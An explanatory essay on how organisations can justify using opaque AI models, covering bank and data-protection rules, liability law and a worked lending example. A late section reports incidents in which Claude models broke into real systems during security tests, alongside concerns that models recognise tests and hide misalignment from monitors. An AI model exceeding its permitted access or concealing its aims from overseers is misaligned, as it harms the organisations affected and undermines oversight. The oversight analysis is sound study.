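SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), so banks have to decide for themselves how to control them. SR 26-2 therefore does not cover a lender's use of a language model to assess applications, but the lender must still give applicants accurate reasons under Regulation B.

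The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a bank may not receive the code, data or method for a model from an outside supplier, but still regards understanding the model's design and performance as sound practice. The UK data protection regulator's guidance deals more directly with the choice of model, but it is not binding law either.

### When a company says it cannot explain

The 2019 Austrian ruling is unusual because it treated giving insufficient reasons for being unable to explain as a failing in itself. Article 12(4) of the GDPR contains a general rule of this kind. An organisation that does not act on a person's request must tell them why within a month, and that they can complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

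A company with good reasons for using an opaque model still has a duty to explain its decisions. The CJEU mentioned the Austrian finding in its history of the case, but its ruling does not let companies satisfy the law by proving that an explanation is impossible. Suppose a lender truthfully reports that it uses a deep network and that no available method can trace how the network reached its decision. The applicant then knows more than CK did, but the lender must still describe how it used the applicant's data.

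Such reasons also don't justify using an opaque model. The applicant learns from them why the lender can't explain the decision now that the model is in use, but not why the lender chose a model with this problem or whether a scorecard would have done as well. The GDPR gives the applicant no clear right to that information. Under the AI Act, the provider's technical file may contain it, but the Act gives the applicant no right to see that file.

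### Rules against using what nobody can explain

France has the clearest prohibition. In June 2018, its Constitutional Council upheld a law allowing public bodies to make individual decisions by algorithm alone, on condition that the body keeps control of the algorithm and of how it changes. The body must be able to explain to the person concerned, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm was applied to them. The Council concluded that a public body cannot base such a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval, or on one whose workings the body cannot disclose because of secrecy.

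The Council's decisions bind all French public authorities, so this limit is law. It is narrower than a ban on neural networks. It does not apply to private lenders, or to officials who use an algorithm as one source among others. A network also does not necessarily revise its own rules in the Council's sense, since developers usually fix the weights before release and can approve each retrained version.

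The condition that the body be able to explain the decision in detail is probably the greater obstacle. A tax office using a fixed neural network would satisfy the rule on self-revision, but it might be unable to explain in detail how the network reached a particular decision. It could easily explain a decision made with a points scorecard.

Financial supervisors have mostly preferred guidance to prohibition. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), compares the approaches of several authorities. The strictest comes from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates. Under its 2022 standards, a bank must not treat a model from an outside supplier as fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model. Taken literally, this would exclude most large language models. In a 2024 UK survey that the paper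 cites, half of the financial firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors offers a wider range of options in guidance from July 2025. It recommends that supervisors require insurers to explain the outcomes of their AI systems meaningfully, especially when these have a material effect on customers or solvency. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise it, an insurer could:

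- use only AI systems that are simple and explainable
- use complex systems only to challenge or fine-tune traditional models
- use a complex system on condition that tools such as Shapley values or LIME accompany it
- consider a simpler model if the risks are high or the explanation tools have serious limits
- adopt and document other safeguards, such as human oversight, if it can't make a highly complex system explainable enough

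These options differ greatly in how much they demand. An insurer that uses only simple systems avoids the problem, while one that adds LIME to a complex system may gain little. In Selbæk and Hammer's test, LIME's explanations reproduced only about half of the variation in the opaque models' outputs. The guidance recognises that such tools have limits. Its last option comes close to a justification for opacity, but it concerns the measures that compensate for poor explainability, not why the insurer needed the complex model.

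To fill that gap, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors could require developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one by showing how much better it performs than rival models in a variety of scenarios. The scenarios should involve substantially different inputs, to help show whether the advantage holds when conditions change. This resembles Rudin's reporting rule, but also requires the developer to defend the choice.

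They would also let supervisors grant exceptions. A bank could use a complex model that does not fully meet the explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" and the shortfall in explainability is limited. The bank would need safeguards such as frequent stability tests, continuous monitoring and automatic shutdown in extreme conditions. For high-impact uses, it would also have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

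The proposal is more practical than the Emirati standard because it allows a large gain in accuracy to count in favor of an opaque model. But it doesn't define a significant improvement, and its stability tests may not reveal an error that a model makes consistently, such as the one in the pneumonia case. The BIS has not adopted the proposal as policy, and the paper states that its views are the authors' own.

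### Who bears the cost when an opaque model causes harm?

Product liability law can make an opaque model expensive, though it doesn't require anyone to justify using one. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older ones.

The new directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work at all. It does not cover refused loans or discrimination. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025. A rejected loan applicant therefore has to rely on other laws, such as the GDPR, which gives a right to compensation.

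Suppose a hospital buys an opaque version of the pneumonia model described earlier. The model rates a patient with asthma as low-risk, the hospital sends the patient home, and the patient dies. The family normally has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the death. With an opaque model, proving this could require an explanation that even the provider doesn't have.

Under the directive, if the family presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the provider to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable way. If the provider fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective.

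Disclosure may not be enough, since the family could not learn from a complete set of weights why the model rated the patient as low-risk. If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, the court must presume what the family can't prove, as long as the family shows that it is likely. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who could prove a causal link only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The provider can rebut the presumption, but an opaque model may make that difficult too, so the opacity then counts against the company that supplied the model instead of the injured person.

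The provider also has a state-of-knowledge defence. The provider is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge was not enough to discover the defect when the product reached the market, or while the provider still controlled it, for example through software updates. The test is the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, regardless of what the provider knew. Member states may exclude the defence within certain limits.

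A provider of an opaque model might argue that nobody could have found the faulty rule inside it. That would be true of many networks, but the defence concerns whether anyone could have discovered the defect, even without reading the weights. In the pneumonia case, researchers discovered the asthma problem by fitting readable rules to the same data. A court could reasonably conclude that a provider with that data could have done the same. The family would then have a strong argument against the defence, and the decision not to try an interpretable model would count against the provider.

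## What should a technical justification contain?

No binding rule sets out how to justify an opaque model, so providers have to rely on guidance. Some of the most detailed guidance is from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, whose advice comes close to making such a justification a duty.

### The UK regulator's checks

The advice on choosing a model is in the ICO's *Task 3*, and it applies to models that an organisation buys as well as those it builds. The organisation should first consider:

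- **The field.** Lending decisions need rigorous justification, which in the ICO's view largely dictates fully transparent systems.
- **The impact.** A model that sorts patients in an emergency department needs more care than one that sorts applicants at a licensing agency.
- **The existing system.** Its accuracy and readability provide a baseline for judging a more complex replacement.
- **The data.** With social or demographic data, the organisation should prioritise interpretable models and avoid black boxes. Opaque models are more acceptable for biological or physical data, for example in predicting the structure of proteins.

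The ICO treats unconventional data about people, such as phone sensor readings, like social data. A lender that uses GPS location to assess credit risk has to record what the location is supposed to indicate about the applicant. For images, speech and video, the ICO accepts that an interpretable model may not be feasible.

An organisation that still prefers an opaque model should also have thoroughly considered the risks, established that it has the capacity to use the model responsibly, and found supplementary tools that explain the model well enough for its field. It should keep a record of how it chose the model. For a lender, whose data mostly describe people's behaviour and circumstances, these requirements amount to a presumption against using a neural network.

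The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Part 2* describes the guidance as good practice, not a statutory code.

The ICO's *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?* is more closely tied to the law because it covers data protection impact assessments, which UK law requires for high-risk uses of personal data. The ICO expects the vast majority of AI uses to need one. The assessment should include evidence that the organisation considered less risky alternatives, and its reasons for not choosing them. Where explainability conflicts with accuracy, the organisation should document why it adopted or rejected particular technical approaches, in enough detail for an audit. A lender could still argue that a less accurate scorecard is the riskier option, but it would have to document that argument.

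The status of this advice may change. Since May 2026, the ICO has had a legal duty to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the code is not expected to take effect until 2027, and that courts will have to take it into account. A&O Shearman's *ICO Launches Call For Evidence On Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the ICO was still collecting evidence for the code in November. It is not yet known whether the code will include the advice on choosing a model.

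### When two models perform equally well

*Opting for the technical solution*, part of the data protection guidelines from the EU-funded research project PANELFIT, says that an organisation should choose an interpretable algorithm over an opaque one if both would provide the service equally well. If there is a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, the right balance depends on the context. Accuracy may matter more in healthcare and explainability in policing, while recruitment needs both. PANELFIT's *GDPR provisions* adds that an organisation that has to use an opaque model should at least look for technical ways to make up for the lack of interpretability.

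Like Rudin's stronger rule, the tie-breaker works only if someone decides how large a difference must be to matter and shows that the difference exists.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates Rudin's view that this burden lies with whoever claims an interpretable model would be less accurate, a claim that "must be tested, not assumed".

Banking supervisors expect something similar for the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2026) expects a bank's internal validators to assess whether the complexity of a machine learning model is justified. It doesn't count logistic regression as machine learning for this purpose, so this expectation doesn't apply to an ordinary scorecard. The ECB wrote this for capital models, but the same test would suit a lending model.

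### Start with the purpose

A lender that wants to use a neural network to decide on loan applications should begin its justification by listing who needs an explanation and what for.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), gives the example of an automated loan decision. To challenge it, the applicant might need to know which data the lender used, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The draft also says that organisations must understand the rules or factors behind such decisions well enough to explain them.

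The lender might list three purposes:

- Refused applicants need to know which facts counted, so that they can correct mistakes.
- Staff who handle complaints need to judge whether the model weighed those facts sensibly.
- Auditors need to find out whether the model treats some groups unfairly.

Each purpose needs its own test. The list also prevents the lender from claiming vaguely that its model "cannot be explained", since the lender may be able to explain it well enough for applicants but not for complaints staff.

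### Give the baseline a fair chance

The justification should next compare the opaque model with the best interpretable model the lender can build from the same data with the same amount of work. Rudin describes an unfair comparison, in which someone tests a decision tree algorithm from 1984 against a deep learning model from 2018 and concludes that interpretable models are less accurate. The lender should record which models it tried, what inputs and settings each one used, and who worked on them and for how long.

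Suppose the lender's team spends three months on the network and one month on an additive model. It tests both on 20,000 past applicants whose records it did not use to build either model. It sets the cut-offs so that both models approve the same number of people who later defaulted. Otherwise, the network could refuse fewer sound applicants simply by approving more applicants overall.

Both models wrongly refuse some applicants who would have repaid. The additive model refuses 355 such applicants whom the network approves, and the network refuses 295 whom the additive model approves. The network therefore makes 60 fewer wrongful refusals among 20,000 applicants, which corresponds to 300 fewer a year.

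A different sample of applicants would have given a somewhat different result. Only the 650 sound applicants on whom the models disagree affect the gap, and its standard error is about √650, or 25.5. The 95% interval is therefore

60 ± 1.96 × 25.5 = 10 to 110

or 50 to 550 a year after multiplying by five. Zero is outside the interval, so this is reasonable evidence that the network is better.

The lender also has to describe how the gap affects applicants. The network would approve 1,775 sound applicants a year whom the additive model would refuse, but it would refuse 1,475 whom the additive model would approve. The net benefit is 300 approvals, but 3,250 applicants would get a different decision. If most of the 1,475 belong to one ethnic group, the network may be the worse choice despite its higher accuracy, so the lender should break both figures down by group.

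The test sample should also be chosen carefully, because a lender normally has repayment data only for people it lent to. If the sample leaves out everyone the old system refused, the result may not hold for all applicants. Credit records can fill part of this gap by showing whether refused applicants repaid loans from other companies.

### Two more months of work

A reviewer would notice that the team put three times as much work into the network as into the baseline. Suppose the lender spends two more months on the additive model. Without looking at the test results, the team cleans up the inputs and adds a few terms that combine two inputs. It then repeats the comparison.

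| | After one month on the baseline | After three months on the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Sound applicants refused only by the additive model | 355 | 333 |
| Sound applicants refused only by the network | 295 | 317 |
| Network's advantage among 20,000 applicants | 60 | 16 |
| Network's advantage per 100,000 applications | 300 | 80 |
| 95% interval | 50 to 550 | −170 to 330 |

The network hasn't changed. It is now alone in refusing 22 more people because the improved additive model approves them.

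The new interval includes zero, so the test no longer shows that the network refuses fewer sound applicants. It doesn't show that the models are equally good either, since the network might wrongly refuse up to 330 fewer people a year, or up to 170 more. But if the burden of proof lies with whoever wants the opaque model, the accuracy argument no longer holds, and the lender should use the additive model.

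The lender could ask for more time to collect evidence. To distinguish an advantage of 80 from zero, it would have to narrow the margin of error from 250 to below 80. That requires almost ten times as many test cases, about 195,000, which is nearly two years of applications. The lender would then have to wait to see who repays. It can use the additive model in the meantime.

It would also help to decide before the test the smallest advantage that would justify losing readability. If the lender had required at least 100 fewer wrongful refusals a year, even the first result would have been inconclusive, because its interval started at 50.

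These intervals account for chance in the choice of test applicants but not in training. A network trained again from a different random start may refuse different people. The ECB expects validators to check how much a model's results change when the bank uses another approach, other settings or another training run. It also wants them to pay particular attention to data from outside the training period. The lender could train the network ten times, report the range of gaps and repeat the test on a later year's applicants.

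### Record the explanation methods that failed

Suppose instead that the gap had stayed at 300 after equal work. The lender would then have a case for the network's accuracy, but it would still have to show why it couldn't make the network transparent. For each method it tried, the record should give the purpose, a pass mark chosen in advance, the result and the date. An invented record might look like this:

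| Method and date | Purpose | Test and pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate tree with 30 leaves, March 2026 | Show staff the overall policy | Agrees with the network on at least 95% of its refusals | 81%, failed |
| Shapley values, April 2026 | Tell applicants which fact counted most | Changing the top-ranked fact lowers the risk more than changing any other, in at least 90% of refusals | 72%, failed |
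| Counterfactuals, April 2026 | Tell applicants what would have changed the decision | The network approves the changed application every time | 100%, passed |

The last row limits what the lender can claim. The lender has a working way to tell applicants what would have changed the decision, and should use it. But it lacks a reliable account of the overall policy and of the main reason for each refusal. This claim is narrower than "neural networks are black boxes", and other people can check it.

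The dates matter because methods improve. A reviewer who reads this record in 2028 would know that nobody had tried any method published after April 2026. For banks' capital models, Management Solutions' *Revised guide to internal models (EGIM)* (2025) summarises the ECB's expectation that banks assess their explanation tools at least once a year and document the tools' limitations.

### Five reasons for lacking the means

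When a provider says that it could not make a model transparent, it may mean any of five things. Each needs different evidence.

| Reason | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| No suitable method exists | A dated list of the methods considered, and why none of them suits this model and purpose |
| A method exists but proved unfaithful | The test, the pass mark, the result, and a check that staff set the method up correctly |
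| A method costs too much | An estimate of the cost, compared with the harm that better explanations or a better baseline could prevent |
| The organisation has no access to the weights | Its request, the supplier's answer, and results from methods that only require running the model |
| The owner refuses disclosure | What a specific disclosure would give away, and why confidential access would not solve the problem |

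Proving that **no method exists** is difficult. A mathematical proof can establish a limit, but usually a provider can only report that it searched and found nothing suitable. That report is more convincing if an outside specialist has reviewed the search. The provider also has to state the purpose for which no method is suitable, because some method can almost always provide partial information.

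If a method **proved unfaithful**, the people who used it may have made a mistake. Selbæk and Hammer describe a tool whose output contains an entry that looks like the obvious one to read but is the wrong one. Reading it reverses every local model, and the explanations then do worse than always predicting the average. One safeguard is to try the method first on a scorecard, where everyone can see the right answer. If it misreports the scorecard's points, its failure on the network is only weak evidence about the network.

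**Cost** can be a legitimate reason for choosing an opaque model. The ICO tells organisations to consider techniques that they can use with proportionate investment and effort. ITPro's *Businesses blame lack of resources for not explaining AI decisions* reports that participants in the ICO's industry roundtables were generally confident that they could technically explain AI decisions, but raised cost and commercial sensitivity as obstacles.

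A provider that relies on cost should therefore give a figure. If the lender's two extra months cost £40,000, that is 40p per application in the first year. The work cut the additive model's wrongful refusals by 220 a year, at a cost of about £180 for each sound applicant who now gets a loan. A lender would struggle to call that disproportionate, though a small charity with 200 applications a year might reasonably say so of the same £40,000.

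**Lack of access** mostly affects organisations that buy a model. It rules out methods that examine the network's internal activity. LIME, counterfactuals and surrogate trees only require running the model, so the buyer still has to try them. Lack of access may result from the buyer's own choice of supplier. The ICO expects buyers to specify their requirements before they buy, and advises them to choose another product if they can't assess whether a supplier's system would comply with data protection law.

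Secrecy is not a technical reason for opacity, because the owner could disclose more and has decided not to. Cofone argues in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (June 2026) that such refusals are policy decisions and that people should evaluate them as such.

A lender can also explain a decision without publishing its model. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) aims for completely faithful explanations that give the formula some protection. For example, a lender could tell an applicant that it refused everyone with exactly the same credit history, which would be true and reveal very little about other applicants. Broader explanations reveal more, and no protection is perfect. But someone who can query a model often enough can copy it even without explanations. A trade secret may therefore justify limits on what the lender publishes, but it doesn't show that the lender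 was unable to explain its model.

Several reasons can apply at once, and the provider should state each one separately. If Shapley values failed a test and the supplier also refuses to disclose the weights, a better attribution method would remove only the first obstacle.

### Safeguards in place of an explanation

If the lender can't explain the network well enough, it has to protect applicants in other ways, such as human review, appeals and monitoring of results by group. The lender also needs evidence that these safeguards work, because some of them depend on the missing explanation. The ICO has warned that a system too complex to explain may also be too complex to contest or review meaningfully.

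Cofone describes a case in which safeguards had little effect in practice. A subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. The company called it a "care-support tool", but journalists at STAT found that managers had set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of its predictions. Patients who lost coverage could appeal. According to a lawsuit, about nine in ten appeals succeeded, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed.

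At those rates, 10,000 refused patients would produce fewer than 20 appeals and at most about 18 reversals. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so this doesn't show that 90% of all the refusals were wrong. But a company that reported only that it had an appeals process would leave out the most important fact, that hardly anyone used it.

For its own network, the lender could have an employee reassess each contested application from the documents, without seeing the network's score. That employee doesn't need to understand the network. Because few people may complain, the lender should also have staff reassess a random sample of refusals. Under the ICO's draft guidance, these spot checks can't replace a person's right to ask for a human review. The lender should publish how many applicants asked for a review and how many decisions changed. If reviewers often reverse refusals,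 the network may be at fault.

The lender can use other safeguards for other purposes on its list. For auditors, it can regularly compare refusal and error rates between groups. For complaints staff, it can keep a running record of cases that contradict its best description of the network, like the "scientific theory" of a black box described earlier. Neither safeguard would show an individual applicant whether the network weighed their circumstances sensibly, and the lender should say so in the justification.

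### Set a date for review

A justification describes the models and methods available at the time of writing, so it needs an expiry date. The ICO recommends reviewing trade-offs regularly, taking into account new techniques and the views of the people affected. The ICO also expects organisations to be ready to halt a system if they can't balance the trade-offs lawfully.

The lender might schedule a review after 12 months, or sooner if it retrains the network, refusals rise sharply or a promising explanation method appears. At each review, it would update the baseline, repeat the comparison on recent applicants and test whether new methods can serve the purposes that remain unmet. A default can take two years to appear, so the first review would have to rely partly on early signs such as missed payments.

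The justification should name the person responsible and state in advance which results would end the network's use. For example, the lender could commit to switching to the additive model if the interval for the network's advantage includes zero. Otherwise, the people who built the network may find a new reason to keep it each year. An independent approval process, which the ICO recommends for decisions about trade-offs, would also help.

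### How to test a weak justification

Some common arguments for opaque models sound technical but contain little evidence. A reviewer can test most of them without reading any code.

**"It was the most accurate model we tested."** The reviewer should ask for the full list of models and the time spent on each. If the list contains only neural networks, or a neural network and an untuned decision tree, an independent analyst can spend a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, on an additive model. In the lender's case, a little over two-thirds of the claimed advantage disappeared after two months.

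**"It finds patterns that people would miss."** This may be true, but Rudin points out that an interpretable model might be able to use the same patterns. The reviewer can ask the provider to identify the most valuable patterns, add them to the baseline and test it again. The ICO found that some banks and insurers already do something like this. They train an opaque "challenger" model on the same data to find useful inputs or combinations of inputs, but still use interpretable models for decisions about customers. If the opaque model keeps its advantage after a serious attempt to improve the baseline this way, the argument for it is much stronger.

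If a provider justifies an opaque model by saying that it comes with explanations, the reviewer should ask which test those explanations could have failed. A quick check is to request an explanation for an answer the model did not give. Rudin shows two heat maps for the same photograph of a dog, one explaining why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a transverse flute. They look almost identical, so the map for "husky" doesn't explain why the model preferred that answer. Providers may not notice this if they only look at explanations of correct answers.

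Cofone argues that "people would game the system" is a good objection only if applicants can easily change the facts in question without genuinely improving their standing. The reviewer can check this for each input. Someone who starts paying bills on time to get a better score has become a better borrower, so disclosing that input does no harm. If a model scores morning applications higher, people could easily exploit that, but the lender should then explain why the time of day affects the decision at all.

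When a company says its model is proprietary or too complex to explain, Cofone recommends asking what a particular disclosure would put at risk. Error rates and the share of applicants refused in each group reveal no code, and a company can calculate them however complex its model is. In the nH Predict case, a US Senate investigation found that the insurer's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the system was in use. The insurer could have reported that figure from its own records without explaining individual predictions. In March 2026, a federal court ordered the insurer to hand over internal documents, but only in certain categories, to certain parties and under set conditions.

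According to Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI*, the ICO told developers of large general-purpose models in October 2026 that they can't use technical complexity to justify failing to meet their data protection obligations.

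## What can the provider of a large language model say?

The lender with the neural network could fit an additive model to the same data and compare the two. The developer of a large language model can't do this, because no interpretable model can summarise a medical file, fix a program and draft a contract. Weight-sparse transformers are far too small for such work, and Guide Labs acknowledges that people can't follow the whole of Steerling-8B. A developer can therefore truthfully report that it found no interpretable model of similar ability, but every other developer can report the same, so this is no reason to build or use any particular language model.

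The model can again be compared with a scorecard once someone gives it a specific task. A scorecard can't draft a contract, but it may be able to sort job applications.

### Building, releasing and using

Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications a year for jobs as warehouse supervisors. It pays for access to a language model that scores each CV from 1 to 10, and it interviews every applicant whose CV scores at least 8. Three decisions lead to this arrangement, and each has alternatives.

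| Decision | Main alternatives | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Build the model | Build a smaller one, or wait | Likely benefits, and risks in training and internal use |
| Release it | Keep it in-house, or limit it to selected customers | Tests for misuse and harmful failures, and the strength of safeguards |
| Use it to sort applications | A scorecard, a questionnaire or human readers | Results on this employer's applications |

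thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes a defence of the first decision by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei argues that a company that shows how to build AI responsibly raises standards across the industry, and that it has far more influence if its own models are among the best. If he is right, that is a reason for Anthropic to build frontier models, but not to give everyone access to them.

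Anthropic treated the two decisions separately. By Amodei's account, it had models of its Mythos class in February 2026 but made them generally available only in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. The concern, as thezvi explains in *Claude Mythos*, was that attackers could use the model to find unknown flaws in nearly all the world's software. At first, Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, who used it for defence. Amodei thinks the company probably lost much of a several-month lead because of the delay.

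The case for the June release doesn't help the employer, because safeguards against cyberattacks have no bearing on whether the model marks down applicants who took time off to care for a parent. Excellent results on CVs also would not show that the model was safe to release when hackers could use it.

Developers may also use models they haven't released. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were heavily using an unreleased model to write software and generate training data. A developer therefore has to justify internal use as well, before any customer is involved.

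### What laboratories publish instead of an explanation

Leading developers publish *system cards* for their major models, describing the tests they ran and the results. Some also publish *risk reports*, in which they use such results to argue that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Neither document explains how a model reaches a particular output.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long. One section concerns *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped its notice:

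- Its experience with earlier models makes such a fault unlikely.
- Experiments with training deliberately designed to produce misalignment suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training these models actually received was also somewhat unlikely to produce it.
- An assessment of the finished models makes it unlikely.

Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose four checks would each miss a fault 30% of the time. If they fail independently, all four miss it in 0.8% of cases. If they all fail whenever a model can tell that it is being tested, they could still miss it in 30%. Experience with earlier models is also reassuring only if those models weren't hiding faults. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

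Reading the model's internals has played a small part in these arguments. The contents list of an earlier Anthropic risk report includes "exploratory interpretability investigations" as one item among many. Anthropic has since added natural language autoencoders to its audits. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview lists opaque reasoning and secret keeping among the capabilities relevant to the model's risk.

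A developer can search a model's past behaviour without reading its internals, as Anthropic did in September. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

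Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It later discovered that this scan had missed some transcripts, and found the fourth case among them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of these, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

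This is useful evidence about how often models broke out of tests, but weaker evidence about why. According to thezvi, a critic accused Anthropic of telling Congress that the incidents were best explained by the configuration error rather than misaligned goals, and of later retreating from that statement. A transcript of a break-in can be consistent with both explanations.

The quality of such documents also depends on the company that writes them. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches and then resigned. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes him as saying that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough".

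### METR's review of the argument

METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three of its researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), wrote that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough.

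The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

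The researchers could accept the conclusion while rejecting much of the argument because the risk depends on two things:

risk = chance of dangerous misalignment × chance that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe

Suppose a misaligned model would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm because it isn't capable enough. The total risk is then at most 1 in 1,000, even if the model is certainly misaligned. A developer can support this claim by testing what the model can do, without knowing how it works inside, as long as the model isn't hiding its abilities. If a more capable model raises that chance to 1 in 10, the developer can only claim the same total risk by showing that the chance of dangerous misalignment is at most 1 in 100. METR found this part of the argument inadequate.

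The argument that risk is low because a model's abilities are limited therefore stops holding as models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also accepted that the risk from earlier models was low, partly because of their limited capabilities, and warned that misaligned reasoning could go unnoticed in tests. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August because of the security incidents.

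The employer can't use this kind of argument, because even a weak model can reject a good applicant, and it may do so more often than a more capable one.

Outsiders lack some evidence only because the provider keeps it secret. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for a separate report on how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that they concluded development was already very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it considered proprietary. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning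 threshold.

Mother Jones adds that companies decide how much access evaluators get, so evaluators are far less independent than bank examiners are expected to be. Limited access can still be valuable. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study that gave METR access to raw chains of thought, which customers usually can't see. In May, METR (2026) found that another section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

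### Does neglecting the research weaken the excuse?

A developer may say that it can't explain its model because no adequate method exists. That is currently true of frontier models, but developers also influence how quickly such methods appear.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argued in April 2025 that interpretability research was in a race with advances in the models. He expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within 5 to 10 years. But he thought that systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but Amodei suspected that even a small one might contain a billion concepts, which would mean that about 3%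 at most had been found.

He also explained that behavioural tests are a poor substitute, because looking for deceit by talking to a model is a little like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but it isn't reliable.

Amodei wrote that interpretability was getting less attention than the stream of new models, although it was arguably more important. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to give it more resources, and set a goal for Anthropic to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

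The developer's statement that no method can trace a model's decision can be true however little the developer spent looking for one, but underinvestment weakens it as an excuse. The employer could not have funded a new science of neural networks, whereas a frontier developer could have contributed a great deal. Amodei's timetable also shows that the problem was foreseeable. A company that expected powerful models to arrive years before the tools to inspect them can't treat the lack of tools as bad luck, and has to argue that building the models was worthwhile anyway.

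The developer can reply that more money might not have produced a method in time. That may be right, since researchers still disagree about basic questions such as how networks store features. Anthropic can also say this with more justification than a company that did little, because it has developed several of the main methods.

A developer that wants to rely on this excuse could publish how much staff time and computing power it devoted to interpretability, compared with training new models. Nobody knows the right proportion, but a company that spent $1 billion on training and $2 million on understanding the result would struggle to claim that it had tried hard. The developer could also disclose whether an unexplained finding had ever delayed a release. Amodei opposed making inspections of models' internals compulsory at that stage, because it was unclear what a law should require, but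 he supported requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release.

### An employer without access to the weights

The employer can send CVs to the model and read its replies, but can't examine its weights or activations. The law firm Debevoise thinks this access is often enough. Its *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) distinguishes explanations of the process, the system's design, the data, the model's inner workings and the *rationale*, meaning the main factors behind a decision. Like other defenders of opaque models, Debevoise compares them with human decision-makers, and it argues that a rationale usually meets people's needs. One of its examples is a tool that scores CVs from 1 to 10 and can name the two factors that counted most.

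The example assumes that the factors listed by the tool are the right ones. But Debevoise itself warns that a language model's explanation of its own output is almost certainly inaccurate, so the employer has to check the factors. It can do some of this through the interface.

| Question | What the employer can do |
|---|---|
| Did the stated reason matter? | Change that detail in the CV and run the model again |
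| Does an applicant's gender matter? | Compare scores for CVs that differ only in the name |
| Which parts of the CV counted most? | Remove sections and calculate LIME scores or Shapley values |
| What is the overall policy? | Fit a surrogate tree to facts from the CVs and the model's scores |
| How did the model compute the score? | Nothing, without access to the weights |

The number of model runs required limits the third method. A CV with 12 sections has 4,096 possible combinations of sections, so computing exact Shapley values for 2,000 applicants would take about 8 million runs. The employer could compute exact values only for a disputed rejection, or estimate them from a sample of the combinations.

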